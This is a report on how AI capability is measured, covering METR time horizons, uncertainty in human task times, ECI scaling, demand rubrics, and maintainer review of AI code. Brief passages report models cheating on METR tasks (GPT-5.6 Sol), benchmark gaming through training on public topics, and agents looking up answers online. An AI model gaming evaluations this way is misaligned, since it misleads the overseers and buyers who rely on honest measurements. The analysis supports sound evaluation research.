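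An AI system averages about 50% success on tasks near its time horizon, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks in all three groups take people about equally long, so a user has to try a task to find out which group it belongs to.

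### Why the error bars widened

For early models, the upper end of the interval was usually three to four times the lower end. The intervals became much wider in 2026, as models approached the limits of the suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
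| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The first four rows come from METR's release of version 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses.

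Adding long tasks makes the estimate more precise. On the original suite, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Version 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then did so well that 31 long tasks were too few to measure its time horizon precisely.

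Suppose, for example, that a better version of the invented agent succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. Its horizon is more than four hours, but how much more depends on the slope. A slope of 2 gives 8 hours, a slope of 1 gives 16 hours and a slope of 0.5 gives 64 hours. Tasks of 16 or 64 hours would show which slope is right. Without them, the computer has to estimate the slope from shorter tasks.

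Better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

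A mistake in the fitting had a similar effect until March 2026. METR used regularization, a common statistical technique that penalises extreme values to avoid fitting noise. Its penalty on steep slopes made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest, so progress looked a little faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller changes for older models.

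Other reasonable curves also produce different estimates. METR tried about a dozen for Opus 4.6, and the highest 50% horizon was about one and a half times the lowest. The curve that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit used the same slope for every model. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours instead of 12, which is a good reason to think the headline figure was too high.

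A few tasks can change a model's time horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When METR used only its private tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine learning research. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. The model may be very good at that kind of work.

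Keeping tasks private doesn't remove every risk of this sort. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that trained its models heavily on those topics could raise the models' horizons without meaning to.

METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That model's horizon isn't known more precisely than Opus 4.6's, even though its interval is narrower. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of Mythos Preview's interval, 55 hours, comes from extending the curve past the data.

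METR could not produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. Suppose an agent passes half its runs on 16-hour tasks, but cheats in half of those passes. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 16 hours if the cheating counts as success, a little over 5 hours if it counts as failure, and 8 hours if testers discard the runs with cheating. None of these methods measures how well the agent would have done if it had attempted the tasks honestly.

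The 80% horizons are in dispute too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because difficult tasks lower the horizon more than easy tasks of the same length raise it. But METR's alternative curves changed Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by only about a factor of two, and one of them was a rolling average of success rates on tasks of similar length, which would have picked up the effect of difficult tasks. A tenfold error on METR's own tasks therefore seems unlikely, though the 80% horizon could still be far too long for other work.

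### How well do we know the human times?

The fit treats each task's human time as exact, but these times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The times are least reliable for the longest tasks, since people had completed timed runs of only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

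Random errors in task lengths can give models too much credit at the top of the range, because some tasks are among the longest on the list only because someone overestimated them. To correct for this, METR tried capping all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also tried adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be 25–40% lower. The extrapolation is shaky, because the same amount of added noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

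Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons instead, because an engineer who gives up after six hours may have shown that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that including such attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the full increase is probably too large. If this correction and the one for noise multiplied, Opus 4.6's horizon would be between 23% lower and 10% higher.

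The reanalysis also includes the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons. This widens the horizons' intervals by only 14%, because independent errors partly cancel. An error that affects every task in the same direction has a larger effect. If all the times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be about 5 or 28 hours. The choice of people could cause such an error, since top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors.

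Doubling times, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon rises by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical engineer. Recent models' horizons would then be too low relative to older models', and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. Systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could also distort the trend, in either direction.

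### The update of November 2026

By late 2026, the best models had become too capable for version 1.1 to measure well. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers the abilities of public models that matter most for speeding up AI research. The new suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The lengths of the added long tasks are estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

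Estimates make such tasks practical to include, since timing even one person on a month-long task would take a month of skilled work. But they also reintroduce noise. If the new estimates are about as rough as the old ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

The length of task that the best models can complete is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Measuring this required longer tasks, because version 1.1 could not reliably measure anything beyond two working days.

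Models did worse on work that requires judgment and gives no quick feedback. In one exercise, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

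Much of this gap probably comes from how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well for programming and mathematics, where a program can check each answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. METR notes that companies can turn any automatically scored task into training material. Scores on a suite of such tasks will therefore tend to overstate how well models do on other work, even if the tasks are long.

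METR has no comparable doubling time for judgment. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to all research work assumes that judgment improves as fast as programming, which nobody has shown.

### The trend and the level

Every version of the measurements shows exponential growth, but the rate depends on the suite and the period:

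| Measurements | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original suite, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Changing the task suite affected the estimated growth rate more than anything in the reanalysis of human times. With version 1.1, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so growth since 2023 looked faster. The two suites share most of their tasks, so they are not independent evidence. The choice of period affects the rate even more, because progress has sped up since 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) compared a jump from 3 to 30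 minutes with one from 30 minutes to 5 hours and found that equal multiples may not be equally hard to achieve.

The long-run trend has been useful for forecasting the time horizon, but recent growth has been faster than it predicted. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for recent acceleration, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours, the best models had reached that upper figure by November, about one doubling ahead of the long-run trend. The evidence for rapid exponential growth on tasks of this kind is therefore strong, but forecasts several years ahead remain very uncertain. In one forecasting model that METR cites, changing a single assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up moves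 the arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

Deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold requires an exact figure for its horizon, though forecasting how much longer horizons will be in a year does not. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours, it couldn't tell from Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours whether the model qualified. That interval spans about 13 months of progress at the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, and knowing the rate doesn't show which end of the interval is nearer the truth.

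The interval is enough for some decisions. If the threshold were four hours, Opus 4.6 would exceed it even at the interval's low end. Ruling out a 40-hour horizon is much harder, because the upper end would have to be below 40 hours, and that end depends most on tasks the suite lacked.

The company could instead test the model on 30 varied tasks that people had completed in about 40 hours each. Getting one successful human attempt at every task would take about 1,200 hours of skilled work in total. If the model solved 25 of the tasks, it would clearly be above the threshold, and if it solved 5, it would clearly be below it. If it solved 15, the company would need to test it on more tasks.

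## What a number on these scales means

At recent rates, the best models gain about 14 ECI points each year and time horizons grow about tenfold. Progress sounds steady in ECI points and explosive in time horizons, although both figures describe much the same models. The conclusions we can draw from such figures depend on the kind of scale they are on.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place may have lost by a stride or by a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a 20-kilogram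 parcel is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one in any unit.

| Claim | Scale it needs | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Ordinal | One runner finished ahead of another |
| The jump from B to C was bigger than the jump from A to B | Interval | It warmed up more on Tuesday than on Monday |
| Progress is accelerating | Interval | The temperature is rising faster every hour |
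| C is twice as capable as A | Ratio | One parcel weighs twice as much as another |

To judge whether a system is good enough, we need only an ordinal scale, provided that we know where the threshold lies on it. Such a scale ranks systems but doesn't measure the distances between them. Similarly, a fairground operator can turn away small children using a single mark on a post, even if the other marks are unevenly spaced. Spacing matters for forecasting how soon a model will reach the threshold.

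### Why order survives and size does not

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning that no existing measure is an interval scale of capability. Any claim about capability requires two inferences, from a score to the skill that produced it and from that skill to what people care about. A mathematics exam, for instance, measures skill at answering exam questions, which is related to being good at mathematics but isn't the same thing.

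If one model scores higher than another, it is usually also more skilled at the test's questions and more useful at work, but not always. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with this skill, the skill has a correlation of 0.7 with usefulness, and scores are related to usefulness only through the skill. Scores and usefulness then have a correlation of 0.56. If both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the more useful one about 69% of the time.

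Differences between scores keep their relative sizes only if both relationships are close to straight lines. Suppose three models get single steps right 90%, 95% and 99% of the time, and a job takes 20 independent steps that must all succeed. The models complete the job 12%, 36% and 82% of the time. The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first in single-step accuracy (four points against five) but almost twice as large in completed jobs. The models rank in the same order on both measures.

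Jo and Wilson found a similar pattern in real scores. They tested seven open models on eight tasks and analysed the results in several ways, including simple averages and item response theory. These two methods mostly ranked the models in the same order, but with different gaps between them. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a higher estimated ability on one, because its questions were harder.

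In some fields the two steps almost disappear. A sprinter's time is very nearly what we mean by speed, and a chess rating predicts who will win, which is most of what we mean by being good at chess. Lewis also accepts that people can compare very unequal gaps without an exact scale. For example, the gap between a beginner in French and a fluent speaker is clearly larger than the gap between two fluent speakers. So the argument weakens precise claims about the size of an improvement more than it weakens rough ones.

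### How the link function sets the gaps

The ECI has numerical intervals because its link function turns scores into distances. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 27% to 88% is three. Other curves give other distances. The table compares three, each scaled so that the step from 27% to 50% is one unit:

| Change in score | Logistic curve | Bell-curve version | Straight line |
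|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 27% to 88% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The curves give similar results in the middle of the range but very different ones near the top. On the logistic curve, a rise from 95% to 99% is a bigger jump than one from 27% to 50%, but on the straight line it is about a sixth as big. We can't tell from the scores which curve is right, since a straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the logistic curve did.

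The index is partly protected against this problem because a model that scores 95% on an easy benchmark usually has mid-range scores on harder ones, and those mid-range scores affect its position most. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor issue, because replacing ECI values with simple ranks produces a similar chart.

The tests may matter more, because changes in them could partly explain the acceleration that both measures show from 2024. Test makers write benchmarks that can distinguish between the models available at the time, and many benchmarks added since 2024 cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of recent models. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks in the ECI have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as the older ones. METR's suite also joins two sets of tasks, one very short and one longer, at about the point where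 models' progress appears to speed up.

Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks alone would not create a false acceleration if every benchmark's curve had the same basic shape, but nobody has shown that they all do. So the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of acceleration than it would be if the two measures had unrelated faults.

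### A straight line and an exponential from the same results

METR's formula for an agent's chance of success has the same form as the ECI's. With *t* for the time a task takes people, *h* for the agent's time horizon and *β* for the slope, it can be written as

*p* = *σ*(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

The logarithm of the time horizon, ln *h*, takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the time humans need for a task takes the place of difficulty. If a company's models start at 0 and gain 2.3 units of ln *h* every year, their horizons grow from 1 minute to about 10, 100 and then 1,000 minutes. The same results form a straight line when plotted in units of ln *h* and an exponential curve when plotted in minutes. ECI values rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon, so the steady rise in ECI and the exponential growth in time horizons are largely the same finding on different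 scales.

Minutes are a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes people twice as long as a two-hour one, but a model with a four-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. Lewis cites horizons of 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (a little below METR's January figure) and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, that step is only about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon, to Opus 4.5.

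Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may partly reflect how much longer people take on harder tasks. A slightly harder crossword can take twice as long, and psychologists often model the time people need as growing exponentially with difficulty. Steady gains in the difficulty a model can handle would then appear as exponential growth in minutes. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes may still be the better unit for estimating how much a longer horizon is worth.

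A forecaster who extends the same curve on a linear and a logarithmic chart gets the same forecast. A straight line through the logarithms is an exponential curve through the minutes, so both give the same horizon for next December. Forecasts differ when one person assumes steady growth in minutes and another assumes steady growth in their logarithm, and only later results can show which assumption was better.

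### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, the same for every AI. The fitted curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. So in this suite, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take a few minutes.

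Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 5.0, 5.2 and 7.0. A model would need to gain only 0.2 units of ability to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another 1.8 to reach 5 hours. An error of 0.1 units in its measured ability would also matter far more between 3 and 30 minutes, where it would change the estimated horizon by a factor of about three.

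To check that the bend was not just noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method made smaller errors than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models, so the study changes our picture of past progress more than the estimated horizons of recent models.

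The study also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). They match them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. So METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

Human time predicts difficulty well across METR's software suite as a whole, but it may not elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found a weak relationship for video tasks and for a broad range of paid work. They also warn that the curve could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. A doubling from 40 to 80 hours could therefore be a much larger or smaller advance than one from four to eight. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*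 (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical problems, likewise treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark. Horizons depend on the tasks and the human baseline, and the S-curve is a convenient shape that does not explain how models solve problems.

### An arbitrary index can still predict

A lender can use credit scores without knowing whether a 50-point difference means the same at 600 as at 750. It only needs to know what share of past borrowers with each score repaid their loans. An AI index with arbitrary units could be useful in the same way. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks should above all predict real outcomes, such as failures in use or user satisfaction. They agree that these outcomes are the final test, but add that a clear account of the ability behind a score helps people see what the score can predict.

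This answers much of Lewis's argument well. Suppose an insurer needs a model that settles 88% of its claims correctly, and finds that models with ECI values of 140, 150 and 160 settle 70%, 82% and 90% correctly. The ECI value it needs lies between 150 and 160. If Epoch AI stretched or squeezed the scale without changing the order of the models, that value would still lie between the same two models. But to predict how a model at 170 would do, the insurer has to extend the pattern beyond its data, and the prediction depends on the scale's spacing.

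The reply holds only if the index predicts results that were not used to calculate it, so a benchmark that contributes to a model's ECI can't also be used to test it. The test should cover new models released within the same few months, because almost any two measures of AI rise together over several years. Whole model families should be left out of the data used to make the predictions, since it is easier to predict one Claude model's results if the data include another. The predictions should also beat a simple rule, such as guessing from the release date, and be accurate near the success rate that the buyer needs. Above all, the outcomes should come from the intended use, such as the share of claims settled correctly or of software repairs that engineers accept.

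*Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) carries out part of such a test. It gives each of 15 AI services seven scores for basic abilities and seven for agentic work, then uses the basic scores to predict the agentic scores of model families left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate than guessing the average score in all seven agentic categories, which is a modest standard. Claude services tended to do better than predicted and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, so a buyer comparing them on basic abilities alone would tend to underrate Claude as an agent.

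### Rating what tasks demand

Researchers can define the levels of an index from the start by what tasks require. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 rubrics to do this. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much there is to do, measured by the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with a description and three examples for every level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard an answer is to guess.

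OpenAI's GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The ratings showed that many benchmarks measure more than their makers intend. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also demands several other abilities. Differences in what benchmarks demand help explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version *Nature* later published, the same model can score above 90% on undemanding "reasoning" tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

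To measure a model's ability in one area, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher and fit an S-curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. Its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If testers added many more level-5 questions, its average score could fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. Unlike an ECI value, this figure also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

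Zhou and colleagues call the result a ratio scale without enough evidence. Level 0 has a clear meaning, but nothing shows that an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2, or that the step from level 2 to level 3 equals the step from 4 to 5. When Romero and colleagues calibrated ratings of this kind against the share of people who would succeed, a difference of one level corresponded to very different changes in difficulty depending on the area. Still, unlike ECI points, the levels have a meaning that people can check by reading the guide.

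### How well the ratings predict success

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict success on a question from its ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Coin-flipping would score 0.5 on this measure and perfect separation would score 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. The averages below give more weight to stronger models:

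| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates, using ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.1 points |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2.2 points |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 | 3.7 points |

The ratings keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs a prediction. But for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the figure fell from 0.85 on new questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. One likely reason is that the collection has few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. The best models of 2026 are far stronger than o1, so predicting their failures would require many harder questions and probably higher levels on the scales.

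Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will succeed on new tasks. The 2025 paper gives 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B in the easiest test, where only the questions were new. If the 88% comes from those figures, it is the share of cases in which the program gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, not the share of its predictions that are correct.

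Predictions like these could help a buyer apply an adequacy threshold. The published abilities mark 50% success, but an insurer that needs 88% could rate its claims and let the AI settle only those with a predicted success rate above 88%. The insurer would still have to derive the 88% from the costs of errors and of the alternative. The predictions would also have to be accurate enough for the stakes. In the earlier example with $2,000 errors, the AI's success rate could be at most 2.6 points below a person's, so predictions that typically differ from actual success by 3.7 points on a new benchmark would not be accurate enough.

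### Matching capability profiles to jobs

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to workplace tasks in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare it to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of attempts at unknown heights. They had two AI models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions for 18 capabilities, dropped two on which the ratings disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight. They then used six AI systems' answers to estimate each system's profile across the eight capabilities.

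The data on jobs came from 410 employees in six kinds of work. Each chose the five most important activities in their job, such as checking or building rapport. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities that mattered most. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric average of its capability scores, weighted by these points. For example, if an activity is weighted 60% to language and 40% to planning, a system with 16 in language and 4 in planning scores 16<sup>0.6</sup> × 4<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 9.2.

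That score can't show whether the system is good enough, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work needs. The system in this example scores 9.2 whether the activity requires a planning level of 2, which it can easily handle, or 5, at which it will often fail. Language may be the most important capability for a receptionist, but the job may need only a level that every system in the study easily exceeds. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores are comparative and don't give a probability of success. They propose using the scores to choose what to try in a pilot.

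The scale has the usual problems with its zero and its spacing. The researchers assume that each extra level multiplies difficulty by about 2.7. They also found that test results can show a system's relative strengths but not its overall level, unless all the systems share a reference constant. In simulations, the correlation between estimated and true overall levels was 0.98 with a shared constant, but only 0.12 when each system had its own. The study's map for one company separates "high" from "low" suitability at the median activity, so about half the activities will count as low however capable the systems become, unless the company sets its own threshold.

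Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second, because nearly every activity relied on the same core of memory, language and planning. A company choosing among these six systems would have learned almost as much from a single ranking as from the detailed profiles.

Testing for adequacy would require rating the demands of actual work on the same scale as the systems' capabilities. Prunty and colleagues consider this impractical for most jobs because few employers have suitable collections of tasks. They add that a task may demand different things of people and of AI, so the predictions would need checking against results in real use. But an insurer with an archive of settled claims could rate 400 recent ones on which it expects an average success rate of 92%, have the AI settle them, and ask senior adjusters to mark the results. If the AI got 92% right, the 95%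 interval would run from about 89% to 95%, above the 88% threshold for claims of that kind.

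## Expert grading and controlled experiments

Expert grading and controlled experiments are two fairly direct ways to find out whether a system with a good benchmark score does useful work. In expert grading, the people who would have to accept the work decide whether it passes, as when senior adjusters mark an AI's claim settlements. This estimates how often the system's output is acceptable, which is close to the success rate in the break-even formula. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly choose which people work with AI or which tasks are done with it. This measures what happens when people use the system, including the time they spend instructing it, waiting for it and repairing its mistakes.

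### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

The maintainers of an open-source software project are the programmers who decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. Automated tests check only whether a change makes the program behave in certain ways. A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

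METR first compared the two standards in 2025, using one model, 18 tasks and its own staff as reviewers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but the reviewers judged that none of its solutions could be merged without changes. With so few tasks, the true share of mergeable solutions could have been as high as 15%.

A larger comparison followed in March 2026. METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Five models had produced the changes, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. The automated tests had passed 265 of the changes, and METR included the 31 that failed to see whether the tests were rejecting good work.

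Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which gives a model with a 34% acceptance rate an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. Their acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower, or 24 points lower after adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency. The maintainers rejected roughly six in ten of the solutions that had passed the tests, and METR puts the share at about half after the adjustment.

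The adjustment is uncertain, because a rate of 68% on 47 changes has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large at either end of that interval, at about 18 or 30 points.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to fix the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only in code quality, on tasks where the older model had failed the tests. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. These differences affect how much work an error creates, since a maintainer can often tidy up clumsy code but may have to start again if the code doesn't solve the problem.

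Overly strict reviewing doesn't explain the result, because it held when METR tried a looser standard. This standard counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met it, but the models still scored only about half as high as they had on the automated tests.

Each model had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write mergeable code. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made the standard easier for the AI to meet. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than five months old when METR published, and several generations have followed it. The study is therefore good evidence that passing tests can overstate usefulness, but poor evidence of how often maintainers would accept a current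 model's work. It's also unclear from the study whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

Tests can also reject correct solutions because, as OpenAI points out, those in open-source projects were written to check one particular change. METR found that the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one of 27 tasks, a far lower rate than in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The samples probably explain the difference. METR rechecked failures by a range of older models, most of which were real failures, while OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model could not solve reliably.

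### A benchmark built on the merge standard

The coding company Cognition has tried to build the maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for their project. The grading combines automated tests with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good solution must meet. Cognition reports that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. The size of that improvement in absolute terms depends on SWE-Bench Pro's error rate. If SWE-Bench Pro passed 20 of every 100 bad solutions, FrontierCode would pass about four.

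Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes how an earlier version turns the rubric into a score. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is an average over five runs. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" gets zero, as does a run in which the agent looked up the answer online.

Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In a November comparison reported in Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at 49.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (45.5%), GPT-6 Astra (42.8%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (41.1%). If the new version gives partial credit as version 1.1 did, 49.1% is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. One agent could earn about that score with full marks on 49 tasks in 100 and a blocker on each of the rest, and another could earn it with half marks on all 100. The first agent would save a maintainer much more work. Cognition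 also reports a pass rate, which is the better figure for deciding whether to use an agent.

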